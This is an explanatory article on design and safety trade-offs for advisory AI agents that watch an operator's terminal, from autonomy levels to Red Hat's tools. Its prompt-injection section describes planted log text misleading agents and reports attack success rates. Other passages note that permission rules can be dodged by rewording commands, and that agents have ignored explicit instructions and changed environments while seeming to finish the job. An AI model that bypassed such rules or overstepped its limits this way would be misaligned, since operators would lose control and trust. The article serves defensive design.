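# Advisory AI agents that watch an operator's terminal: design choices and safety trade-offs

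## What an advisory terminal agent does and where its authority ends

An advisory terminal agent is an AI system that reads what an operator sees on a workstation or server, suggests what may be wrong, and leaves any change to the operator. The operator is the person responsible for the machine or service, typically a system administrator or an on-call engineer. Two other kinds of agent do similar diagnostic work with more authority. An ask-first agent can run commands once a person approves them, and an autonomous agent decides on changes and makes them without approval at the time.

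Suppose a web server has become slow and its operator logs in to find out why. Any of the three agents could start by reading memory figures and recent error messages, and any of them might suspect that this morning's software release leaks memory. The advisory agent reports this suspicion and suggests checking whether memory use began to climb before the release, in which case the release is probably not to blame. The operator makes the check, decides what to do, and types the restart command. An ask-first agent would show the operator a restart command and run it if the operator agreed. An autonomous agent would restart the server and tell the operator afterwards. A restart clears the server's working memory, so if the diagnosis was wrong, the autonomous agent may have destroyed the evidence of the real cause before anyone could save a copy.

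Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, sold for its Azure cloud, covers this whole range. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large online services running.) In the documentation's example of Review mode, the agent finds that high memory use is slowing a production application, proposes a restart, warns of 30 to 60 seconds of possible downtime, and shows buttons to approve or deny. In the example of Autonomous mode, the agent restarts a slow application in staging, a copy of the production system used for testing, and tells the operator afterward. In ReadOnly mode, which Microsoft intends for agents that only monitor, the agent takes no action.

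A terminal is the text window in which the operator types instructions and reads the computer's output. A command is one such instruction, for example to list the running programs or delete a file. The shell is the program that reads each command and runs it. According to GNU's *Shell Operation*, the shell first splits the line into words and expands any shorthand, such as a pattern that stands for many filenames. A log is a program's record of its own events, usually with one dated line per event. An incident is an unplanned fault that harms a service, such as an outage or a severe slowdown.

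Shell shorthand matters for safety because a command's effect can differ from what its text suggests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tried to delete a file named "~" and instead deleted the user's home directory, because the shell expands a bare tilde to that directory's path.

A language-model agent combines a language model, which takes in and produces text, with a set of tools. The model cannot run anything itself, so it writes a request to use a tool, and an ordinary program called the harness carries out the request and returns the result. This repeats until the task ends. The harness can also refuse a request or hold it for a person's approval, so designers can use it to enforce limits that the model's output cannot override.

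### Five functions and five levels

An operator's work on an incident divides into functions that a machine can take over separately. Monitoring is watching for signs of trouble, and investigation is working out what the trouble is. Approval is deciding that a particular change should go ahead, and execution is making the change. Self-directed follow-up is checking whether the change worked and, if it did not, undoing it or trying something else until the service is back to normal. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues) defines Google's five levels of autonomy in terms of these functions. The last column below places the three agent types on that scale.

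| Level | Monitoring | Investigation | Approval | Execution | Self-directed follow-up | Agent type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Machine | Person | Person | Person | Person | None |
| L1, assisted | Machine | Machine | Person | Person | Person | Advisory |
| L2, partial | Machine | Machine | Person | Machine | Person | Ask-first |
| L3, high | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | Person | Autonomous, for well-defined cases |
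| L4, full | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | Autonomous |

Google labels the approval column "Mitigate" but defines the levels by who approves. Its written description also lists monitoring at L0 as human work, while its table lists it as automated. The table is closer to ordinary practice, since automatic alerts long predate language models.

L1 and L2 differ in only one cell, because at L2 the machine carries out the change instead of the operator. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) identifies this shift from suggestion to execution as the main source of operational risk. Using public issue reports, the paper confirmed 547 safety failures of coding agents, which write software and run commands, and rated 326 of them high or critical in severity. However, the sample cannot show how much safer advice is, because when an operator follows bad advice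 and breaks a server, the damage looks like human error and may never be reported in the agent's issue tracker.

Google's Incident Hypothesis tool, which works at L1, gives the on-call engineer one credible lead and suggests how to verify it. In a controlled comparison, this information alone cut the mean time to mitigate (the average time from the start of an incident until it stops affecting users) by 10%. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report the number of incidents or a margin of error, so the result is better evidence that advice helps than of how much it would help elsewhere.

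The levels fit actions better than products. Google's AI Operator, an agent that responds first to production alerts, works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. If the risk looks high at that moment, a separate control program can lower an L3 request to L2, which sends it to a person. Google also describes a command-line assistant among its L1 tools, but that assistant is not advisory, because it can start a traffic drain (moving users away from a failing site) once a safety service has cleared it.

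Google also intends systems to move up the scale over time. It treats human approval at L2 as either a fallback when a safety check fails or a temporary stage for building trust. A designer may reasonably stay at L1 permanently, and any move to a higher level should wait for test results.

The same level number can also mean different things in different schemes. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. In that scheme, an agent that asks a person to approve consequential actions is at level 4 of 5. In Google's scheme, L4 means that the agent handles a whole incident alone. A buyer who is told that an agent is "level 4" needs to ask which scheme is being used.

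### What "a human in the loop" leaves open

Companies and regulators often respond to worries about AI agents by promising a "human in the loop." *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to three fields in which the human had different roles. The human's job was to prevent unintended harm in aviation and to authorize consequential actions in the debate over autonomous weapons. In machine learning, the human's responses became training data. An engineer who clicks "approve" may be doing all three jobs.

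Recent papers define "human in the loop" in conflicting ways. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) say a human is in the loop when the process cannot produce its result without that person's contribution. An operator who reads advice and then types the command clearly meets that definition. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) reserves the term for systems in which the AI drives the decisions and people step in selectively, and it calls the advisory arrangement "AI-in-the-loop".

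Baum and Laux's version is more useful to a designer because it addresses what happens when the person does nothing. They compare two neighbouring steps on an older scale of automation. On one, the computer acts only if the human approves. On the next, it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. If the operator is away from the terminal, the computer will still act under the veto rule but not under the approval rule.

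In the slow-server example, an operator with an advisory agent chooses the command, and may choose one the agent never mentioned. With an ask-first agent, the operator can stop the restart, but the agent has chosen which action to propose. With an autonomous agent, the operator may learn of the restart only from a report, and can then repair any damage or change how the agent behaves next time.

A user who sees and approves only a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error in a command's arguments, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes. For example, someone who agrees to "free some disk space" without seeing the delete command cannot notice that it names the wrong directory.

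An operator may also have to approve some of an agent's actions but not others. Microsoft's Review mode shows approval buttons only for operations on Azure infrastructure, so the agent may need permission to restart a service but not to send an email about it. A new Azure agent starts in Review mode, but each incident response plan defaults to Autonomous, although Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents. An operator who checked only the agent's general setting could wrongly believe that it will always ask for approval.

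### Limits by instruction and limits by access

A designer can limit the agent by instruction, telling the model not to change anything, or by access, giving the agent no means of changing anything. The two limits produce identical behaviour as long as the model follows the instruction.

Instructions may not restrain an agent when the model errs. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, and in 56 of them the model had failed to follow the user's explicit instructions. Sometimes the model acknowledged the instruction and went ahead anyway. In other cases the harness had shortened a long session to fit the model's context window, and the instruction had been lost. A better model might fix the disobedience, but it can't follow an instruction that is no longer in its context. These counts don't give a failure rate, because people don't report sessions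 in which nothing went wrong.

In controlled tests on system tasks, *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that coding agents disturbed the surrounding environment in up to 53% of cases, for instance by installing software, often while appearing to complete the job. After a year of running Azure SRE Agent in production, Sanchit Mehta of Microsoft concluded in *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment.* (2026) that telling an agent in a prompt what it should do cannot guarantee what it will do.

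Limits on an agent's access vary in strength. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, the program enforces permission rules, while instructions only shape what the model tries to do. But a rule that matches the text of a command can miss the same action written differently. For example, a rule against commands that begin with `git push`, which uploads code, does not catch `git -C . push`. In 77 of Zhong and colleagues' reports, the restrictions covered an agent's built-in file tools but not the shell, so the agent could use a shell command to print files that the built-in tools were blocked from reading.

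An account without write permission is a stronger safeguard because the operating system checks every attempt to write, however the command is worded. A designer can also give the agent a fixed set of read-only tools instead of a shell, as Red Hat does. Google bars agents from using their developers' standing credentials and grants them permissions only when a task needs them.

An agent described as "read-only" may still be able to request more authority. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes the sandbox, which fixes what its coding agent Codex can technically do, from the approval policy, which fixes when Codex must ask. With a read-only sandbox and a policy of never asking, Codex can only read files. With the same sandbox and a policy that lets it ask, Codex can request permission to edit files, run commands or use the network, which makes it an ask-first agent that starts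 with read-only access. Microsoft's "Reader" permission level similarly gives the agent read-only access but, after explicit approval, lets it temporarily use the user's own permissions to make a repair.

In the strict sense, then, an agent is advisory only if nothing the operator says can lead it to make the change itself. Its authority ends at giving advice, but it can still cause harm. Of the harmful file operations that Zhong and colleagues classified, 17% leaked secrets such as passwords and access keys, which an agent can do without write permission. The operator may also misread the agent's advice or rely on it too much.

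### What a designer has to decide

The designer of an advisory agent first decides what the agent can see, because the terminal text that contains the evidence may also contain passwords. The designer then decides how far the agent may investigate on its own, and which commands it may use without changing the system. Next, the agent needs a way to form and rank hypotheses, which are proposed causes of the fault that a further observation could support or weaken. How the agent presents them will affect whether the operator tests the leading hypothesis or acts on it without checking.

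A designer who wants an ask-first agent must also decide which commands need permission and what the operator sees before granting it. Deciding whether to let an agent act at all requires comparing the risks, including the risk that a person carries out a bad suggestion in good faith. Training and testing come last, along with the decision about whether the results justify giving the agent more authority.

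## Choosing what the agent can see

An advisory agent can diagnose a problem only from the text it receives. Terminal capture records the commands and output of a terminal session for the agent to read. In the slow-server example, it would supply the recent error messages, but it would supply memory figures from before the release only if the operator had printed them. A designer can give the agent more or less than this, but each addition also exposes more text that the diagnosis doesn't need.

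### From one output to the whole machine

In the narrowest method, the operator pastes one piece of output into the agent or sends it through a pipe, a shell feature that passes one program's output to another. The agent sees only what the operator picked. An operator who suspects a memory problem will probably send memory figures, so the agent is unlikely to discover that the disk is full. A plain pipe also leaves out the command itself and any error messages the program writes to its separate error channel. Little is exposed if the operator reads the text before sending it, but that is hard with a log of several thousand lines.

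With capture on request, software saves each command's output as the operator works, and the operator later tells the agent which output to read. Nobody has to guess in advance what will matter. The agent still can't see output from before the capture began or from another window. The saved file holds everything the session printed, including output the operator never sends, so it needs its own protection.

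An agent can also read the terminal live. Programs such as tmux, which show several shells side by side in panes, keep each pane's recent text and can copy it to another program. The agent's software can instead read the pseudo-terminal, the channel that carries keystrokes to the shell and output back to the window. Either method lets the agent react to an error before the operator asks about it. A copy of the pane misses text that has scrolled out of the pane's memory, and a raw copy of the channel is cluttered with the cursor codes that text editors use to redraw the screen. Live reading also exposes everything that appears in the pane, including text unrelated to the fault, so iTerm2, a Mac terminal program, puts its AI's access to the terminal behind permission settings.

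Recording a whole session preserves the order of events, such as the operator editing a configuration file an hour before the server slowed down. The Linux program `script` records a session by saving everything the terminal displays. It can also record what the operator types, including passwords that never appear on the screen. A session recording misses changes that colleagues made from their own terminals or through a web dashboard, and most of what it contains is unrelated to any fault.

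Host logs and metrics give the agent the widest view. A metric is a measurement taken at regular intervals, such as memory use each minute. Logs and metrics cover the hours when nobody was logged in, so they are usually the only way to tell whether memory use began to climb before a release. They may also contain customers' names and requests. A designer can limit the agent to chosen files, as Red Hat's MCP server does with a list of permitted logs.

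Raw logs are also hard for a model to interpret. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) describes them as wordy, inconsistent across systems, and liable to change format whenever the software changes. Operations software therefore usually turns log text into structured events, groups them by server or request, and picks out anomalies. According to the paper, developers who test an agent on clean logs but deploy it on messy ones will misjudge how much autonomy it can handle. With an advisory agent, the same mistake would lead operators to trust its advice too much.

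Capture on request is a reasonable default, because the agent can ask for any further output it needs and the operator can review it before sending it. This adds delay, which matters most during an outage. A team that needs faster answers could start by giving the agent standing access to metrics, which are numbers and so rarely contain passwords.

### Red Hat's command-line assistant

Red Hat's *Interacting with the command-line assistant powered by RHEL Lightspeed* describes an advisory agent for Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL), an operating system widely used on servers. The agent uses capture on request. The operator types `c` and a question, and the assistant sends the question to Google's Gemini model with relevant passages from Red Hat's documentation. The assistant has no direct access to system information, so if the operator asks how much memory is free, it can only suggest a command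 that would show the answer.

Red Hat's manual *Command Line Assistant* describes a program that captures terminal output only after the operator runs `c shell --enable-capture`, and only in that terminal session. The program saves the output to a file in the operator's home directory. Typing `c -w 1 "what is this?"` sends the question with the output of the latest command, while `-w 2` selects the command before that. Pressing Ctrl+D ends the capture.

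The operator can easily be wrong about what the model received. If someone pipes in output, attaches a file and types a question, Red Hat's assistant sends the file and the question but ignores the piped text. It also limits the size of the input, originally to 2 KB and to 32 KB since RHEL 10.1. In Red Hat's example of the size warning, a user tries to send 478 KB under the older limit, so the model would receive less than 0.5% of it. An interface could prevent this confusion by showing the exact text it sent beside each answer.

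Red Hat tells users not to enter personal, confidential or business-sensitive information, or "system data information". Read literally, the last item rules out most terminal output. Yet in Red Hat's own troubleshooting guide, the operator submits a security log entry containing a process number and a port number. An organisation that adopts the assistant will need a more specific rule, such as allowing operators to send service logs but not configuration files.

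The same guide shows how much a single log entry can improve the advice an operator gets. A web server fails to start on port 12345 because SELinux, a Linux security system that restricts what each program may do, is blocking it. The operator asks several general questions and tries a series of commands that don't solve the problem. One of these commands permanently allows the web server to open outgoing network connections, which is unrelated to the fault, and the guide never includes a step to reverse it. The operator gets the command that works only after submitting the SELinux log entry. Withholding context protected the data, but it led the operator to weaken the server's security needlessly.

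Red Hat keeps complete transcripts, including the operator's questions, the full message sent to the model and the reply. One copy stays on the operator's system, by default in an unencrypted database. The service keeps its own log, which Red Hat may use to improve its products. An operator can clear the local history with `c history --clear`, but this may not erase the service's copy.

### How secrets get into terminal text, and what it costs to keep them out

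Operators display secrets on the screen during ordinary work. Environment variables, which are named settings that a program inherits from the shell, often hold access keys, and a single command prints all of them. Configuration files mix passwords with harmless settings. For example, the configuration file for Red Hat's assistant can contain a database password, so an operator who displays the file to troubleshoot the assistant may expose that password. Red Hat also supports storing the password separately in encrypted form. Tokens, which prove that a program has permission to use a service, appear in output when a program prints its full network requests for debugging.

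Redaction is the most direct remedy. A filter searches the text for likely secrets and masks them before anything leaves the machine. It will miss secrets in formats that its authors didn't anticipate, and if they make it stricter, it starts to remove evidence. The SELinux entry from Red Hat's guide, cut down to its essential parts, looks like this:

```
denied {name_bind} comm="httpd" src=12345 tcontext=unreserved_port_t
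```

The web server, `httpd`, tried to claim port 12345, and SELinux refused because of the label on that port. Suppose a filter masks every number of five or more digits, in case it is an account number, and every value longer than 15 characters, in case it is an access key:

```
denied {name_bind} comm="httpd" src=[REDACTED] tcontext=[REDACTED]
```

The model can still infer that SELinux stopped the web server from binding to a port. But the repair command must include the port number, which is no longer in the model's input.

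A filter can also hide a difference between two secrets. If an application is using an old database password and the database expects a new one, masking both as `[REDACTED]` conceals the reason for the failed login. Numbered placeholders such as `SECRET_1` and `SECRET_2` would keep the mismatch visible, as long as the filter always gives the same secret the same number. The filter then needs a table that links numbers to secrets, and somebody has to protect it.

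A second remedy is to capture output but not keystrokes. This keeps out passwords typed at a hidden prompt, because the terminal doesn't display them, but not passwords typed as part of a command, which the terminal does display. The designer gives up little by doing this. For instance, if the operator mistypes a hidden password, the agent will see only that the login failed.

Running the model locally avoids sending the text to an outside provider but somewhat reduces quality and speed. Red Hat offers an offline version of its assistant that uses Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini model and needs 10 GB of disk space. On a machine without a graphics processor, it also needs 8 GB of memory and answers slowly. At launch, the assistant's client program timed out after 30 seconds, and the first question of a session could exceed that limit because the model was still loading. Red Hat intends the offline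 version for individual systems, not for a shared server with many users. A local model does not protect the transcripts stored on the machine's own disk.

The last remedy is to delete captures quickly, which limits what a later leak can reveal. But a team that deletes everything after a day can't compare this week's fault with last week's, or find out what the agent had read when it gave bad advice. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends, mainly to limit costs, that records hold identifiers and hashes (short fingerprints of a text) with pointers to the full content. A team could keep those small records for months and delete the full text much sooner.

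### Monitoring the operator

A terminal recording can reveal how quickly the operator works, which mistakes they make, and what they do when nothing is broken. Masking passwords doesn't hide any of this, and an employer may be tempted to use the recordings for other purposes, such as judging performance or training a model.

Meta ran into trouble with a much broader kind of recording in 2026. In April it announced the Model Capability Initiative, which gathered training data for AI agents from its U.S. employees' computer use. Entrepreneur's *‘This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable’* reports that the software logged mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in approved work programs and took periodic screenshots. Meta said it would use the data only to train AI. Its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told staff they could not opt out on a work laptop.

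Meta's tracking software collected data from people who had never installed it. In May, Paul and Sterling of Reuters reported that it covered more than 200 apps and websites and captured messages that colleagues abroad sent to U.S. staff. One employee analysed the log files and found that the software also collected copied text and web addresses and stored them unencrypted, though Meta called the analysis "fundamentally inaccurate". More than 1,800 employees signed a petition to end the programme, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). In June, Meta let staff pause the tracking for up to 30 minutes at a time.

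Then the collected data leaked inside the company. Outlook Business' *Meta suspends internal AI training programme amid privacy breach* (2026) reports that Meta discovered the flaw on June 18 and that its first patch failed to secure the data. Four days later Meta suspended the programme. IBTimes UK's *Meta's Creepy Model Capability Program Unmasked* reports that an internal security notice seen by WIRED described exposed employee data in 45,000 database tables. The data included private conversations, performance records and the full text of employees' AI prompts. Bosworth admitted that the rollout had not met the standards of Meta's privacy review.

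The cause was a mistake in access permissions, not an outside attack, according to The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026). Meta said it had no indication that employees had improperly accessed the data. The programme was still suspended in September, and Meta indicated that taking part would be optional if it returned.

Meta was collecting training data rather than diagnosing faults, but a store of terminal recordings would hold some of the same material, and a permissions mistake could expose it in the same way. Anyone who keeps such a store should limit access to the people working on the incident and, before collecting anything, check from an ordinary employee's account that the limit works. If the check fails, collection should wait until a fix passes the same check.

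Getting an operator's consent is harder than getting access to the terminal. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, an employee's consent is rarely considered free, because refusing an employer is difficult. TechTarget's *Meta's AI training with keystrokes* (2026) notes that some U.S. states, including California, require written notice of electronic monitoring. An employer shouldn't rely on a pop-up with an "agree" button. A better design leaves capture off until the operator starts it for one session, as Red Hat does, and ensures that an operator who declines loses only the agent's help. Using the recordings for training or performance reviews should require a separate agreement. The operator also can't consent for colleagues whose messages appear on the screen, which is a good reason to capture one terminal instead of the whole desktop.

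People should also be able to have their recordings deleted. Meta told staff that it could not look up or delete one person's records because it had separated the data from their identities. Removing names does little to protect people in terminal text, which is full of usernames and file paths. Filing each recording under a session number that its operator knows would make deletion possible.

### Text written by outsiders

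Some of the text in a server's logs comes from strangers. A web server typically records the address each visitor requests and a description of the visitor's browser, both supplied by the visitor's software. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) argues that designers should therefore treat logs as untrusted input. The danger is prompt injection, in which text that an AI reads steers it away from what its user asked for. Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* explains that a language model receives its instructions and outside material as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them.

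Read-only access prevents the agent from acting on a planted instruction, but the agent can still pass bad advice to an operator who can act. Planted text can also mislead without giving an instruction. For example, a false error message that blames the database could send the investigation in the wrong direction. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* points out that fabricated evidence is especially persuasive when it comes from a system whose other findings have been sound.

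One defence is for the harness to label everything the agent reads with its source. Where the log format allows, the harness can also separate the fields that a visitor fills in from those that the server writes. The model shouldn't apply these labels, because planted text could mislead it into labelling that text trustworthy. The agent should also link its conclusions to particular log lines and times. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* calls a summary without such links unsafe to act on. The links let an operator see when a diagnosis rests entirely on text that a visitor supplied.

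Designers can also screen content before the model reads it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reviews a set of attacks in which misleading log data led operations agents to compromise the systems they were managing. A filter that used the data's structure to clean it blocked those attacks without hurting normal performance. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how Claude Code keeps suspicious material but adds a warning to it. For diagnosis, a warning is often better than deletion, because a strange log entry may be real evidence of an attack on the server.

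Screening is useful only if it leaves harmless text alone. In the UK AI Security Institute's *CodeIPI* (2026), a test of coding agents that can run shell commands, no model raised a false alarm. But the test had only 10 harmless samples, so the true false-alarm rate on similar material could be as high as about one in four. Server logs contain many more than 10 odd but harmless entries.

The third defence is corroboration, which means that before the agent presents a cause as likely, it should find support in a source that the same outsider could not have written. If log entries point to the database as the cause, the agent can suggest checking the database's own count of open connections. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) proposes two suitable checks. One compares the events that a program sent with the events that arrived, which can reveal tampering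 in transit. The other looks for a single source that accounts for most of the bad results, such as one customer behind 90% of the reported failures. Corroboration takes time and fails if an attacker controls both sources, but it works against false evidence that contains nothing a screening filter would recognise.

Vendors' figures on prompt injection mostly come from tasks other than watching a terminal. In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, a testing company commissioned by Anthropic, tried 72 prompt injection scenarios 10 times each on Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Anthropic did not see the scenarios beforehand. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, in which a separate model reviews actions in place of a person. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex's comparable mode, 5.83% of attempts succeeded. OpenAI has since released a new version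 of that mode, which could change the result.

The test provides little evidence about how much auto mode itself contributes. With those safeguards off, attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, which left auto mode almost nothing to stop. The attacks had also been optimised against an older Claude model. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) asked for more independent confirmation. Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that worked 80% of the time (Willison, 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*).

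Server diagnosis also differs from the tasks in the test, where agents called tools and used a web browser. Trajectory Labs counted an attack as successful if it produced an irreversible harmful action, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud. An advisory agent that cannot take such actions would have no successful attacks counted against it, yet a planted log entry could still lead it to blame the wrong component. A test for diagnosis would need to mix misleading log entries with real evidence of a fault and count how often the agent names the wrong cause.

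## Letting the agent investigate without changing the system

An advisory agent that only reads captured terminal text can't run commands on the server, so the operator has to run every check it suggests and send back the result. This is safe for the server but slow, and a busy operator may skip a check that would have shown the agent was wrong.

A designer can give the agent a fixed set of read-only tools that developers wrote and reviewed in advance, such as a function that lists running services. The agent can then follow a lead through several steps by itself, as long as it has a tool for each step. If the agent can write its own diagnostic commands instead, it can investigate anything its account allows, including faults nobody anticipated. However, nobody has reviewed those commands beforehand, and some may change the system.

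Red Hat's MCP server for RHEL offers both fixed tools and model-written commands. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard that lets AI applications use outside tools. Red Hat's *Security Best Practices* calls the fixed tools safe for production systems, but its *Chapter 11. Using the MCP server for RHEL to enable AI assistants* labels the software a developer preview and warns against using it in production. That warning is the better guide because it also covers bugs and missing support.

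### Red Hat's fixed tools

The MCP server runs on the operator's workstation, next to an AI application such as Claude Desktop. When the model requests disk usage, for instance, the MCP server logs in to the target machine over SSH (an encrypted connection for remote login), runs a command Red Hat chose in advance, and returns the output. The model picks the tool and the machine but can't write the command. PyPI's *Linux MCP Server*, the download page for an early version, lists 18 tools for examining hardware, services, running programs, logs, network connections and disks.

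In Red Hat's first demonstration, the agent reported that a server's main filesystem was nearly full, then found a 25 GB file in one directory and 24 GB of data in another. It also examined a failing web server and wrote step-by-step repair instructions. The agent was strictly advisory because its tools gave it no way to carry out those instructions.

Fixed tools can reveal things that terminal capture would miss. In *Interactive System Troubleshooting with AI* (blog.hofstede.it), the operator asked what services a home server exposed to the network. The agent noticed an open port used by a helper program for network file sharing and suggested checking whether anything still needed it. A passive agent would have known about that port only if the operator had already listed the open ports.

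Red Hat's allowlist of log files applies only to the tool `read_log_file`, which opens no files unless the operator sets the list. That is a sensible default, because forgetting the setting makes the agent less useful but doesn't leak data. However, Red Hat's *Configuration Reference* also lists a general `read_file` tool, and the only limit it gives for that tool is a maximum size of about 1 MB. Other tools read the system journal, which may contain the same messages as a log file the operator left off the list. The permissions of the account that the MCP server logs in with are therefore a more dependable limit on what the model can read.

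By default, the MCP server also verifies each target machine's host key, which proves that it has reached the right machine and not an impostor that could supply false logs. Red Hat warns against disabling this check on untrusted networks. But the sample SSH configuration in its manual includes `StrictHostKeyChecking no`, which turns the check off for ordinary SSH connections. An operator who copies the sample should remove that line.

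### Commands that the model writes

Red Hat later added an optional feature called guarded command execution, which lets the model write shell scripts and run them on the target machine. Red Hat's *Guarded Command Execution* calls the feature experimental. The model also writes a plain description of each script and labels the script as read-only or not.

A second language model, the gatekeeper, then checks that the script matches its description, that a script labelled read-only is read-only, and that the code is clear and free of security risks. It also applies a policy, which customers can't yet change, that allows the script to install software only from sources already configured on the machine and forbids any other downloads from the internet. The gatekeeper returns a status such as OK, POLICY or DANGEROUS, with feedback that the first model can use to correct the script.

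If a read-only script passes, it runs without anyone's approval. If a script would change the system, the operator normally has to confirm it first. Where possible, the MCP server runs both kinds of script in a sandbox using `systemd-run`, a Linux program that starts a command as a temporary service so the operating system can restrict it.

The customer chooses the gatekeeper model, so its quality varies. Red Hat's table of three tested models has question marks instead of scores, and Red Hat advises against using models smaller than those three. It also describes the sandboxing as "currently rudimentary". If the first model labels a harmful script read-only and the gatekeeper misses the error, no person will see the script before it runs. Customers can require confirmation for every script, but Red Hat recommends against this because too many requests would make operators less attentive.

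Confirmation can also depend on the AI application. Some applications can display Red Hat's own approval window, while others rely on their built-in confirmation. In Red Hat's training lab, the command-line application goose approves every request automatically by default, so the learner has to type `/mode approve` before beginning the exercise. If an operator forgot that step, the agent would act without asking first.

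### A full filesystem with 9.7 GB free

Red Hat demonstrated guarded command execution on a fault that the fixed tools could not diagnose. Users got an out-of-space error when they tried to create files in the filesystem `/app1`, although the operator could see plenty of free space.

The cause was a shortage of inodes, the records that a Linux filesystem keeps for each file or directory. The number of inodes is limited, so millions of tiny files can use them all up while much of the disk remains empty. The table below shows the agent's work in order.

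| Step | What the agent did | Result | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Called the fixed disk tool | 9.7 GB free, about 51% of space in use | Observation |
| 2 | Wrote and ran `df -i /app1` | All 12,583,104 inodes in use | Observation |
| 3 | Wrote a script to count files in each top-level directory | About 12.5 million inodes in `/app1/source` | Observation |
| 4 | Opened the manual page for `xfs_growfs` | Instructions for raising the limit | Observation |
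| 5 | Checked the current limit | Inodes may occupy 30% of the space | Observation |
| 6 | Ran `xfs_growfs` after the operator clicked Allow | Limit raised to 35% | Change |
| 7 | Ran `df -i /app1` again | Free inodes available | Observation |

After step 2, the agent reported the cause and cited both disk readings as evidence. The operator then asked which directory was responsible, prompting step 3. The application's owner was unavailable to confirm whether the files were safe to delete, so the operator asked the agent to raise the inode limit as a temporary workaround. For step 6, the model marked its script as not read-only, so the approval request appeared.

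The model-written command in step 2 reported inodes, which the fixed disk tool does not. Red Hat could add an inode count to that tool, but developers can close such gaps only after someone discovers them. A passive agent could also have solved the problem by suggesting `df -i` to the operator. Letting the agent run the commands itself saved the operator time, especially in step 3, where finding the directory by hand would have meant writing a script or counting one directory at a time.

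Step 6 was only a short-term fix. Raising the limit from 30% to 35% allows about one-sixth more inodes, enough for roughly 2.1 million more files. An application that has already created 12.5 million files could use those up too. Red Hat says the team should agree on a permanent fix with the application's owner, such as a regular cleanup, and then apply it across the company's machines with conventional automation software.

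In the demonstration, the agent also had more authority than it needed for the diagnosis. Only an administrator can change this limit on a Linux system, so the agent must have had administrator rights in step 6. Unless the MCP server switched accounts partway through, the agent had the same rights in steps 2 to 5, when nobody was approving its scripts. A read-only account would probably have worked just as well for the diagnosis, and with it step 6 would have failed even if the operator had clicked Allow.

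### Why "read-only" needs enforcement outside the model

Many commands that operators use to look at a system can also change it. The command `find` lists files, but with the option `-delete` it removes them. `journalctl` displays the system journal, but `journalctl --vacuum-time=2d` deletes archived entries more than two days old, which may include the evidence of what went wrong. In the PostgreSQL database, `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` runs a query to measure how long each part takes, so if the model puts it in front of a DELETE statement, PostgreSQL deletes the rows.

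A rule that permits these commands by name would therefore permit the damage too. A gatekeeper model may catch a dangerous option, but it is also a language model, so the same unusual script could fool both it and the agent. The operating system or database can enforce permissions without relying on either model.

Even a read-only command can do harm by using up resources on an overloaded machine. Counting 12.5 million files requires reading a great many directory entries from disk, which will slow the service further if the disk is already the bottleneck. A query that scans a large database table can do the same. The risk grows when an agent runs several checks at once. Google's AI Alert, a read-only system that gathers evidence before an alert reaches the on-call engineer, queries many sources in parallel and usually has about two minutes to finish. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say that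 Google requires rate limits for its agents and automatic circuit breakers to stop an agent stuck in a loop.

Reading can also expose data that the investigation doesn't need. In the blog.hofstede.it session, a check on whether one service was running also returned the command lines of the programs inside it. Those were harmless, but some programs take passwords on the command line. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, warns that its operations agent does not filter personal information out of its summaries and advises customers to remove it from their logs before storing them.

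### Accounts, roles and limits

The simplest way to keep an agent from changing a Linux system is to give it a separate account with few permissions. In Red Hat's manual, the operator creates a user called `mcp`, without administrator rights, and gives it its own SSH key. Adding the user to the groups `adm` and `systemd-journal` lets it read more logs without making it an administrator.

A restricted account may give the agent an incomplete view. According to Red Hat, some hardware details require administrator rights, and a full list of network connections may too. An agent that sees no connection from the web server to the database might conclude that the connection has failed, when its account just isn't allowed to see it. The harness should attach a note to any result that the account's permissions may have cut short. If a missing detail matters, the operator can personally run the one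 command needed to get it.

Even an ordinary account can usually write to its own home directory and to temporary storage, so a careless script could still fill the disk. A sandbox can prevent this. For example, `systemd-run` can make almost the whole filesystem read-only for a single command and cap that command's memory and processor time. The designer has to specify these restrictions, because `systemd-run` does not apply them by default.

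Databases need their own restrictions because a Linux account's permissions don't govern what the agent can do after logging in to a database. Those restrictions are set through a database role, an account inside the database with its own list of permitted operations. To investigate many faults, the agent needs only performance statistics, which PostgreSQL's built-in `pg_monitor` role provides without giving access to customers' records. PostgreSQL also has settings that make a session read-only and limit how long queries can run, but the agent can turn off both from within the session, so they only guard against accidents.

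A team can also have the agent query a replica, a continuously updated copy of the database that accepts no writes. This keeps heavy queries off the main database. But a replica doesn't show which sessions are blocking each other on the main database, so the agent will still need limited access to the main database to diagnose that kind of fault.

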